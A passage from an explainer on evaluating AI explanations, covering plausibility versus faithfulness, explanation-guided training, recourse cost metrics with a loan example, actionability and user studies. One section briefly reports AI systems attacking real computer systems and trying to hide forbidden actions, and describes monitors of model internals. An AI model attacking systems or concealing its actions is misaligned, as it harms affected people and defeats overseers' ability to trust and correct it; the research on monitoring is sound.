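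| Implausible | The model has a fault, or has found something people missed | The explanation is unreliable, and the model may be fine |

The model's influence on the score also makes it hard to compare explanation methods. Jin and colleagues applied the same twelve methods to models for two medical tasks. The models were right 89% of the time on brain tumours and 70% on knee lesions, and the explanations were significantly more plausible for the tumours. The methods' scores on the two tasks were only moderately correlated, so the method that scores best on one model may not do so on another.

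### Objections to plausibility as a goal

Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), argues that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. If developers optimise for persuasion, their aims conflict with that person's.

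Jin and colleagues go further and object to choosing among explanations by plausibility even when they assume the explanations are already reasonably faithful. One of their reasons is that people can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. Suppose a model identifies a bee partly from the flower beneath it. A heat map over the flower may puzzle the viewer, but a caption saying the model used the flower makes the reasoning clear, even though a flower is a bad reason to call an insect a bee. Optimising for plausibility would discourage such explanations.

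Their main concern is plausible explanations of wrong answers, which they call misleading explanations. In a comparison of 16 methods on the brain tumour task, the methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This follows partly from the definition, because a method that makes all its explanations more plausible also makes its explanations of wrong answers more plausible. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the comparison can't show whether the same pattern would hold among equally faithful methods.

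A mathematical argument supports the concern. Jin and colleagues consider a person who either accepts the AI's answer or keeps their own. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, then so is the person's decision to accept, and the team's accuracy is

*T* = *qm* + (1 − *q*)*h*,

where *m* is the model's accuracy, *h* the person's accuracy and *q* the share of answers the person accepts. *T* always lies between *m* and *h*, so the team can never beat its better member. If the model is right 80% of the time, the person 70%, and the person accepts three answers in four, the team is right 77.5% of the time.

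A person and a model working as a team can be more accurate than the model alone only if the person accepts the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones. Suppose the model is right in 80% of cases, and the person accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The accepted right answers make up 72% of all cases, and the person decides the remaining 20% alone. If the person gets 70% of those right, assuming their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, this adds 14 points and brings the team's accuracy to 86%. If the developers made every explanation more convincing, both acceptance rates would rise towards 100% and the team's accuracy would fall towards the model's 80%.

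Jin and colleagues therefore want explanations to be plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong. An evaluator can check this by correlating plausibility with the quality of the model's decisions. In earlier work, they found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 methods on brain scans.

### Arguments in favour

Defenders of plausibility reply that an explanation has to connect with what its reader knows. They start from an idea in Miller's 2019 work on explanation, that the person who receives an explanation should find its facts true or likely. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) draws on this idea in its rubric for scoring explanations, which lets evaluators mark down a justification if they find its evidence implausible. The rubric isn't meant to test truth, and the paper acknowledges that rewarding plausibility might encourage deception. Dembinsky and colleagues also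 keep plausibility as a desired property of explanations in their 2025 framework for metrics, because it helps people accept and interpret them.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats plausibility as one of five quality criteria and describes how it supports comprehension. One expert interviewed for that research pointed out that generative AI can add false information, but also correct information that wasn't part of the original classification. For example, our lender's notice could explain that people with high debts have less room in their budgets for a new repayment. This wouldn't describe anything in the model, but it would help the applicant understand the −6. Another expert warned that the risk grows as explanations move away from the model's raw numbers, because readers no longer know where the information comes from.

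*Sensible AI* (2022) applies Karl Weick's work on how people make sense of events. Weick held that people need a good story more than an accurate one. This implies that readers may never take in an explanation that doesn't fit what they know, and that once they have a plausible explanation, they are unlikely to look for a more accurate one. In the paper's example, a radiologist using a model that relies on spurious correlations may not try to interpret its heat map accurately.

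The two sides partly agree. None of these defenders claims that plausibility is enough by itself, and Jin and colleagues accept it as a step towards measuring something more useful. Sun's thesis takes the middle position that faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader are complementary and no single metric is enough. The two sides still disagree about whether developers should choose or train explanation methods for high plausibility. The critics have the better argument, because the defenders' points mostly concern how to word a true explanation, and a developer can improve the wording without changing the reasons the explanation gives.

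The loan example also shows that implausibility can help the reader. If one of the three missed payments on file belongs to another customer with the same name, "You missed three payments" will seem wrong to the applicant, who missed only two, and lead them to dispute the record. A loan officer who has only the file would rate the same sentence as plausible.

### Training models to give plausible explanations

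Some developers optimise plausibility directly. In explanation-guided learning, they train a model to minimise

prediction error + λ × (distance between the model's explanations and human reasons),

where λ sets how much the explanations count. The hope is that a model whose explanations point to the right evidence will also use that evidence.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested this hope. They trained image classifiers to recognise items of clothing pasted onto unrelated photographs, and planted shortcuts in the training images. In one version, a coloured square in the corner matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of images. In others, the shortcut was the background or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the classifiers on images where the shortcut was random. The "human reasons" were the outline of the clothing.

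Two of the training methods constrained the explanation, one by penalising attribution outside the outline and the other by pulling the attribution map towards it. They raised plausibility, measured by Importance Mass, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Another method added training images showing only the clothing. It improved plausibility less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and the models relied more on the clothing. It worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, like the corner square, and less well for the tint.

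None of the methods reliably made the explanations more faithful, as measured by a test similar to incremental deletion. With the strongest corner-square shortcut, a combination of the methods improved accuracy, made the model rely more on the clothing and produced much more plausible explanations, but the faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it shifted what the model relied on. Before the training, explanations that pointed to the square could be highly faithful because the model was using it.

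They interpret the results through Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. The plausibility gains support this reading because they were clearest for explanation methods closely related to the one used in training, and weaker for others such as LIME and SHAP. If the model had learned to look at the clothing, one would expect all the methods to show the change.

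The experiment used artificial images, and the researchers don't regard it as a general argument against explanation-guided learning. They say such training can work when the human reasons reflect real causes, and cite a study of cracks in materials that took its target explanations from the physical stress around the crack tip. But more plausible explanations don't show that the training made a model use better evidence, so anyone who claims that it did has to test the model's behaviour.

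### Fluent explanations and missed errors

Language models write explanations that sound reasonable whether or not the answer is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied how such explanations affect people's decisions. The participants were students who earned money for each correct answer, so they had a reason to catch the AI's mistakes.

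In one experiment, 27 participants solved puzzles by finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heat map.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
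| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation produced a small but statistically significant increase in confidence (*p* = 0.010), without making people more accurate.

A second experiment gave similar puzzles to 100 new participants, with 20 in each group. The AI was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. Participants who read a language model's explanation rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in about 13 of 80 such cases (16.2%), compared with about 30 of 80 (37.5%) for participants who saw the AI's estimated probability for each option.

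According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox* and stated that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence and reliance. The more careful revision of August 2026 reports no statistically significant difference in corrected errors among the four groups with AI help (*p* = 0.055), and their overall accuracy was similar. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It is also hard to compare the explanations with the probabilities, because they came from different AI systems, whose wrong answers may not have been equally easy to spot.

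Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was again wrong on four.

| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
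| A language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

This time the language model's explanations worked significantly better than the others. Participants who read them were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. This may be because readers can check a verbal argument directly against a verbal question, but have to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The two experiments also used different AI models, so Cohen and colleagues can't isolate the cause.

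The experiments didn't measure plausibility itself, but participants rated how clear, understandable and trustworthy the help was. They gave the highest ratings to the probabilities for the puzzles and to the language model's explanations for the logic questions, which also led to the most corrected errors. The experiments therefore don't show that people catch fewer mistakes with the help they find most convincing. But even with the best help, participants left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

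## Measuring actionability

An explanation can be complete, compact and plausible without being actionable. Liao and colleagues call an explanation actionable if it helps the user decide what to do next to reach a goal. They say evaluators should measure actionability against that goal, either by asking users or by observing whether they succeed. Our applicant's goal is to get the loan, while an engineer at the lender may want to fix the model. The best-developed formulas measure actionability for people in the applicant's position.

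### Distance and cost

Recourse is a change that a person can make to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. Algorithms usually look for the cheapest change that works:

minimise cost(*x*, *x*′), provided that the model approves *x*′ and *x*′ is in *A*(*x*).

Here *x* describes the applicant now, *x*′ describes the applicant after the change, and *A*(*x*) is the set of situations this applicant could reach.

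Our applicant needs 12 more points. Three plans would each provide exactly that:

- Plan A: no missed payments instead of three (3 × 4 points)
- Plan B: a debt ratio of 20% instead of 50% (30 × 0.4 points)
- Plan C: a debt ratio of 30%, and one account instead of five (20 × 0.4 points, plus 4 × 1)

The simplest measure of cost is the number of features that change, or *L*₀. Other measures include the size of each change. Because payments, percentages and accounts have different units, we first divide each change by that feature's typical spread among applicants. Suppose the spreads are 1.5 missed payments, 10 percentage points of debt ratio and 2 accounts. If *d*ₖ is the scaled change in feature *k*, then

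*L*₁ = |*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + … + |*d*ₙ|,

*L*₂ = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²).

| Plan | *L*₀ | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no missed payments | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | No |
| B: debt ratio of 20% | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| C: debt ratio of 30%, four accounts closed | 2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | Yes |

No other plan beats plan A on any of the three measures, so an algorithm that ignored *A*(*x*) would recommend it, even though our applicant can't go back and make the payments on time.

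B requires a smaller change than C by *L*₀ and *L*₁, but C requires a slightly smaller change by *L*₂, because squaring penalises one large change more than two moderate ones. The ranking also depends on the scaling. If debt ratios typically varied by 15 percentage points instead of 10, B would require the smaller change on all three measures.

Plan A can still be a useful explanation if it leads the applicant to dispute a missed payment that belongs to another customer. Correcting that mistake adds 4 points, and the applicant can then gain the remaining 8 by cutting the debt ratio to 30%, without closing any accounts.

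### Limits and preferences

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) sorts methods partly by the limits they can handle, and distinguishes unconditional limits from conditional ones. In our example, the applicant can never reduce the number of past missed payments, but may be able to close an account after paying off its balance.

Some limits also differ from person to person. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), researchers showed 41 participants plans with five features and altered the plans step by step. Participants had clear thresholds for features such as income and credit score. When a plan they had preferred crossed one of these thresholds, they abandoned it and said it wasn't feasible. Rounding the figures to make plans easier to take in didn't make them more popular. Instead of inferring such thresholds, a lender could ask applicants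 for their limits and exclude any plan that exceeds them.

Preferences can enter the formula as weights:

weighted cost = √(*w*₁*d*₁² + *w*₂*d*₂² + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ²).

Suppose one applicant doesn't mind closing accounts and gives that change a weight of 0.25, while another relies on several accounts and gives it a weight of 4. With every other weight at 1, plan C has a difficulty of 2.2 for the first applicant and 4.5 for the second. Plan B has a difficulty of 3 for both, so the first should choose C and the second B.

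*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) warns that weighted costs aren't comparable across different preferences, so it reports the cost with all weights set to 1. By that measure, plan C has a cost of 2.8 for both applicants. The paper also measures how often a plan asks people to change the features they least want to change.

All of this assumes that the cost function reflects real effort. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody had seriously benchmarked these functions, either computationally or with people. It proposes four metrics to check whether a cost function meets the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance.

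In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), three research assistants imagined themselves as 100 different users, each with given preferences, and compared two plans without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the plan fitted to the user's preferences in 57% of cases and the other plan in 25%. But the assistants could see the preference scores, so the test mostly confirms that the algorithm used the scores as intended. It provides little evidence about whether real users would carry out the algorithm's plans.

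### Following the advice and benefiting from it

A cheap plan is worthless if nobody follows it. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, a paper mainly about using language models in place of study participants, propose a metric that includes both uptake and benefit:

*M* = E[Follows × Benefit].

"Follows" is 1 if the user carries out the recommended action and 0 otherwise. "Benefit" is what the action brings if the user carries it out, and E is the average over all users and AI systems of interest.

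Suppose that getting the loan is worth €2,000 to the applicant, and that nobody follows plan A, 30% of applicants follow plan B and 50% follow plan C. We invented these rates, but more applicants might follow C than B because it requires a smaller repayment. If the debt ratio is total debt divided by annual income, an applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €20,000 has to repay €12,000 under plan B and only €8,000 under plan C.

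| Plan | Features changed | Follow rate | Benefit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0% | €2,000 | €0 |
| B | 1 | 30% | €2,000 | €600 |
| C | 2 | 50% | €2,000 | €1,000 |

The best plan is the one that changes the most features. An evaluator who scored the plans by sparsity would have put it last.

Kenny and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with each other and with no explanation, and they consider the ranking more important than the raw values. The comparison with no explanation avoids crediting the notice with things people would have done anyway. If 20% of declined applicants would have paid down their debts and closed accounts without advice, the notice for plan C accounts for only 30 of the 50 percentage points, or €600.

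Multiplying the average follow rate by the average benefit gives the right answer only if the two are unrelated. In general,

E[Follows × Benefit] = E[Follows] × E[Benefit] + Cov(Follows, Benefit),

where the covariance is negative if the people who gain most are the least likely to follow the advice. Suppose half of all applicants would gain €1,000 from the loan and follow plan C, while the other half would gain €3,000 but can't afford the repayments. The average benefit is still €2,000 and the follow rate is still 50%, but *M* is only €500.

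The benefit is also uncertain. The applicant's oldest account counts in their favour, so closing it as part of plan C could bring the score back below 60. All three plans land exactly on the approval line, so they would no longer lead to approval if next year's model were slightly stricter. A plan with a few points to spare would be more reliable, although fewer people might follow it.

Offering several plans, which recourse researchers call diversity, can raise the follow rate. If 30% of applicants would follow B and 50% would follow C, including 20% who would follow either, a notice offering both would have a follow rate of 60% and an expected value of €1,200.

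Evaluators also have to decide whose benefit counts. Kenny and colleagues allow the formula to include gains to others, such as the interest the bank earns. That makes sense for measuring total value, but a lender could then get a higher score by steering applicants towards its most profitable loans. An evaluation on the applicant's behalf should count only the applicant's benefit, minus the costs of following the plan.

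Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object to the whole trend towards feasible and actionable explanations. They argue that recourse explanations have conceptual pitfalls and can lead to "explanation hacking", which undermines their ethical status. Plan C shows one way this could happen. It has the applicant close four accounts, although the number of accounts explained only 1 of the 22 points in our original table, and it leaves out missed payments, which explained 12. An applicant who mistook the plan for the reasons behind the decision would be badly misinformed. The lender should therefore give the reasons and the plan separately, and evaluators should score them separately.

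### Distance and willingness to act

Research on recourse generally assumes that people will accept and act on the plan that requires the smallest change. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) note in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had verified this assumption, and they tested it with 362 participants. According to Kenny and colleagues, the study gave people in Japan a personalised scenario in which a lender had rejected their loan application. Each participant rated five plans, two that changed few features and three chosen at random.

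Kenny and colleagues describe the main finding as a moderate correlation between a plan's distance and people's willingness to act on it. Distance is therefore a useful but limited guide to willingness. A correlation of 0.5, for instance, would account for only a quarter of the variation. A moderate correlation could also arise if people liked the very nearest plans and were indifferent among the rest. Distance would then not help in choosing between two demanding plans such as B and C.

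In *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025), the same team tries to improve the measure with a formula that also includes how relevant each feature is to the decision criteria. This could matter for plan C if applicants see no connection between the number of accounts they have and their ability to repay a loan.

Participants can also rate their willingness to follow a plan 6 out of 7 and then repay nothing, so these ratings are likely to overstate how often people would follow the plans. The ratings may still rank the plans correctly, provided people don't exaggerate more for some plans than for others.

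### Explanations that add nothing

Recourse concerns one decision about one person. Explanations can also teach people something they can use in later decisions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared such explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no new information.

Their 189 participants chose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. In this task, claiming later brings higher monthly payments but leaves fewer years to receive them. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the best answer. One group also received a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. A second group received an actionable one, for example that this person would live long and should therefore file later to get higher payments. The third group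 received no explanation. All three groups then judged ten new cases without help, and earned more money the closer their answers were to the best ages.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (*p* = 0.0025) and earned larger bonuses. Compared with people who got no explanation, the actionable group earned significantly more (*p* = 0.036), but the difference in average error was not significant (*p* = 0.073). The results therefore only partly support Shymanski and colleagues' statement that the actionable group outperformed both other groups. Bonuses and average error can give different results because a choice four years off earned no bonus,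 the same as a choice eight years off.

The surveys showed no significant differences between actionable and placebic explanations. Participants in the two groups were almost equally satisfied with the AI agent (*p* = 0.84), and a separate test found their satisfaction ratings equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The evidence on perceived helpfulness is less clear, because ratings leaned towards the actionable explanations (*p* = 0.091) and a larger study might have found a significant difference.

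People who did better in the test tended to be more satisfied with the practice section (the correlation between satisfaction and error was −0.39), but their satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to their performance. A developer who asked users only whether they liked the explanations would have had no reason to replace the placebic ones.

The same team's earlier study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), gave a similar result for chess. Participants practised puzzles involving forks and pins, two common tactics. The placebic explanations said that a move was the most advantageous, while the actionable ones named the tactic, for example a pawn forking the king and a rook. Participants scored higher if they solved puzzles quickly and in few moves.

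During practice, when participants could see the recommended moves, the placebic group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations. Once the help was gone, the placebic group's average score fell by 21%, while the actionable group's rose by 2%. In the test, the actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group but not significantly higher than the group without explanations. Again, none of the survey ratings differed significantly.

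The chess results are weaker evidence. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because participants hadn't finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This removed many of the worst performances, which matter for judging whether an explanation taught people anything.

Both studies are good evidence that evaluators should include a placebic group. Comparing people who receive an explanation only with people who receive none can't separate the value of the content from the effect of receiving a message. The fall in the placebic group's chess scores also shows why evaluators should test people after the help is removed, if the purpose is to teach them.

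### Actionability for researchers and developers

Actionability also matters to people who study or build models. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that research on the workings of neural networks has had too little practical impact, and that it most lacks a way to judge whether it is useful. They call such work actionable if its insights guide actions towards goals outside interpretability research. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without those insights.

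Orgad and colleagues grade work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. A vague remark that the work could help safety research scores low, and exact instructions score high. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that the action has useful results.

| Concreteness | Validation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences with the right name |
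| High | Low | Untested proposals for checking scientific models in order to build trust in their predictions |
| High | High | Methods for correcting a fact stored in a language model without full retraining |

The lender's engineers could use the same scales. In the earlier example of a model that deducts 15 points for applications after midnight, "the model may treat some applicants unfairly" would score low on both. "Remove the time of application from the model" is concrete, but to validate it, the engineers would have to remove the feature and check that the model still predicts defaults as well as before.

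Orgad and colleagues describe these grades in words and don't provide a formula, but they do propose more specific criteria for each kind of action. When researchers want to change a model's behaviour, the most important comparison is with simpler methods, such as rewording the prompt or training the model on more examples. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other. They cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability methods for steering language models. In the loan case, a table of average scores by hour might have revealed the midnight penalty without any explanation method.

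A change should also be specific, fixing the target behaviour without harming other abilities, and it should work on other models and inputs. Explanations for users should be judged by whether they help people make better or faster decisions, and those for regulators by whether the method makes oversight feasible and cheaper than blunt measures such as halting a system's use.

Some of the paper's examples meet these standards well. One team used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model, to find harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data. The team then got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the data. Another team extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. In a competition to find backdoors hidden in image classifiers, people using interpretability tools detected 49% of them, significantly more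 than with methods that rely on a dataset.

Another of Orgad and colleagues' examples is less convincing. They cite a system that matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost by sending each question to a suitable model, but they acknowledge in an appendix that it used a separate scoring function rather than interpretability techniques. By their own definition, the system is evidence that uncertainty estimates are useful, but not that interpretability research is.

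Orgad and colleagues also respond to three objections. One comes from David Bau, a researcher who defends curiosity-driven work and argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights. They reply that they want to track actionability, not require it of every paper. This is a reasonable answer as long as reviewers treat the actionability grade as information. If reviewers used it to decide what to publish, early work such as the GPT-2 circuit would be harder to publish, even though Orgad and colleagues credit it with laying the groundwork for later research.

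The second objection is that only safety should count as a goal, because insights that improve performance could also make AI more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader framework that includes safety and performance, but stating that preference doesn't answer the concern. An evaluator who shares the concern can still use the two scales, but would have to count only validated improvements in safety.

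Other critics doubt that actionability is achievable. Orgad and colleagues admit that, for many lines of research, they lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives without much extra effort. They point to the successful examples and the field's youth, and they want researchers to compare interpretability with ordinary methods. The call for comparisons is their best reply, because the results could also prove the critics right.

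### Shorter-term goals at AI companies

Some of the field's largest teams have already changed how they choose projects. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly, and that it would measure progress with empirical feedback.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

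Lindsey argues that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's outputs may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also points out that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

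This choice of actionability over completeness makes some of the work easier to evaluate. A monitor either catches a harmful action or misses it, so researchers can count detections and false alarms without deciding how much of the model they have explained. Evidence that the new work is more useful would have to come from results such as these detection rates, and from checking whether simpler monitors would have caught the same problems, not from two companies' decisions to change direction.

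### Actionability outside the real application

Liao and colleagues consider actionability "hard to operationalize without running an application-grounded evaluation", meaning a test with real users doing a real task.

Recourse research supports this claim. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) presents a method that learns a user's preferences from a handful of questions, and it acknowledges that researchers should ideally test such methods on real users. It says such tests were still missing because they require a realistic situation in which participants feel unfairly treated by an automated decision about their own lives. Tominaga and colleagues' personalised scenario came closer to this but still measured only what people said they would do.

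Some evidence also goes against the claim. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) describes a questionnaire for rating how actionable an explanation is. The ratings agreed with the judgments of separate participants who compared explanations in pairs, so its ratings probably separate better methods from worse ones. But both groups were giving opinions, so their agreement doesn't show that people would be more successful with the higher-rated explanations, and the placebic studies are a reason to check.

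Those studies are a counterexample when the goal is to learn a skill. The participants had little at stake, but they had to apply what they had learned, and the researchers could score their answers objectively. The claim is also too strong for many engineering goals. If an explanation leads an engineer to change a model, the engineer can often test the new version on a benchmark without recruiting participants.

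For recourse, it is risky to follow Liao and colleagues' advice to concentrate on other criteria when a full study isn't possible. The explanation "With no missed payments, you would have got the loan" would do well on most of those criteria, because it is true to the model, short, easy to understand and plausible. But it is useless as a plan for an applicant who missed payments, because they can't undo them.

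A program can catch this failure with a list of features that nobody can change. It can also discard any plan that the model would still decline, because Kenny and colleagues' formula multiplies two factors and a zero in either rejects the plan. It can't choose between B and C this way, because the lender would first have to find out how many applicants would rather repay another €4,000 than close four accounts.

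## Testing explanations with people

Studies with people range from tasks that take a volunteer a few minutes to experiments in which professionals do their real work under controlled conditions. The table lists four common designs, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| Design | What participants do | What researchers record | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | Rate statements about an explanation | Ratings | Whether people like the explanation and feel they understand it |
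| Simulatability test | Predict the model's output | Correct predictions | Whether people can anticipate the model |
| Decisions with AI advice | Make their own decision after seeing the AI's | Accuracy, speed, wrong advice accepted | Whether the explanation improves decisions on that task |
| Trial in the real application | Do their own job, or act on a decision about themselves | The same, plus real consequences | Whether the explanation helps the people it is meant for |

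### Satisfaction questionnaires

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known questionnaire and separates an explanation's "goodness" from users' satisfaction with it. Independent researchers judge goodness with a checklist. Users rate their own satisfaction, defined as how far they *feel* that they understand, after they have worked with the system.

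The satisfaction scale has eight statements, which researchers adapt to their own system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and includes these three:

- "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works."
- "The explanations of how the trained model works contain sufficient details."
- "The explanations of how the trained model works appear complete to me."

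The other five cover whether the explanations satisfy people, tell them how to use the model, serve their goals, show how accurate the model is and let them judge when to trust it.

Users can't reliably answer all of these questions. An applicant who gets our lender's two-reason notice may strongly agree that it appears complete, because nothing in the notice shows that four other features affected the score.

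Hoffman and colleagues validated the scale in two small studies. In one, 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers judged whether each draft statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. The team dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. Agreement on the statements, which could range from −1 to 1, averaged between 0.43 and 0.60 for different groups of raters. The researchers considered this reasonably high, although 0.43 is below the recommended minimum of 0.50. The statements also had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. The statements could still be measuring something other than satisfaction, such as politeness.

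The other study had eight students and junior researchers rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and mistakes. The good ones scored much higher, but with eight raters the difference fell short of the usual significance threshold (*p* < 0.08). Even a clear result would have shown only that the scale can detect deliberately poor explanations, whereas developers usually have to choose between two reasonable explanations.

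A later journal article, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), also covers curiosity, trust, users' mental models and the joint performance of person and AI. For mental models and performance, it gives alternative methods, with the strengths and weaknesses of each.

Many other questionnaires have less evidence behind them. In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often adapt scales from psychology and rely on the quality of the originals. For instance, the System Causability Scale adapts a popular usability questionnaire and has been validated only in one small medical pilot. Wijekoon's team developed a new scale for conversations in which a user gets several explanations. For example, a declined applicant might ask for the reason and then for ways to improve. The scale covers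 learning, usefulness for the task, fulfilment of the user's goals and engagement.

Asking people to rate an explanation on more qualities doesn't necessarily provide more information. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared two explanations of why a system had labelled product reviews as fake or genuine. One was a written list of reasons and the other highlighted words in the review. Participants rated both on six qualities, but their ratings of satisfaction, understandability, trust and decision support correlated with one another at 0.93 to 0.99. The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every answer. Only mental effort was clearly separate, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35.

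The written reasons scored highest on all six qualities. However, the researchers had asked a language model to write them as a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so the high trust ratings may mostly show that the model followed instructions. The study didn't test whether the reasons helped people spot fake reviews.

### Simulatability tests

In a simulatability test, participants predict a model's output, so their answers can be marked right or wrong. In a forward test, they see a new input and predict the output. In a counterfactual test, they see an input with its output and predict the output for an altered version of that input. For our lender, participants in a forward test could predict whether a new applicant got the loan, and those in a counterfactual test could predict our applicant's result with a lower debt ratio.

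Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe several ways such tests go wrong, including that an explanation can reveal the answer. Our lender's table includes the applicant's total of 48, so anyone who knows the approval line can tell that the application was refused without understanding the model. In a forward test, researchers should therefore explain some cases and test people on others.

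Participants can also predict a model's outputs well while ignoring the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the true answers can predict 90% of its outputs by giving those answers. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so this strategy would predict only 50% of them. They also required an answer to every question, because otherwise a method that explains only a few easy cases would look better than it is.

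The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples without explanations and made predictions about new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again.

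The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives rules that almost guarantee the model's output, and the prototype method shows a similar known case. The decision-boundary method shows step-by-step edits that change the output, and the composite method combines these three with LIME. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

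| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on census records (*p* = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (*p* = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, one such result would be unsurprising even if no method worked. Most of the estimates also had a margin of error of about 10 points, so the study could have missed useful improvements.

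Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The composite was among the highest rated, although it produced no clear improvement. For film reviews, the researchers estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings and accuracy could be modestly linked, but a developer couldn't rely on the ratings to find the explanations that work.

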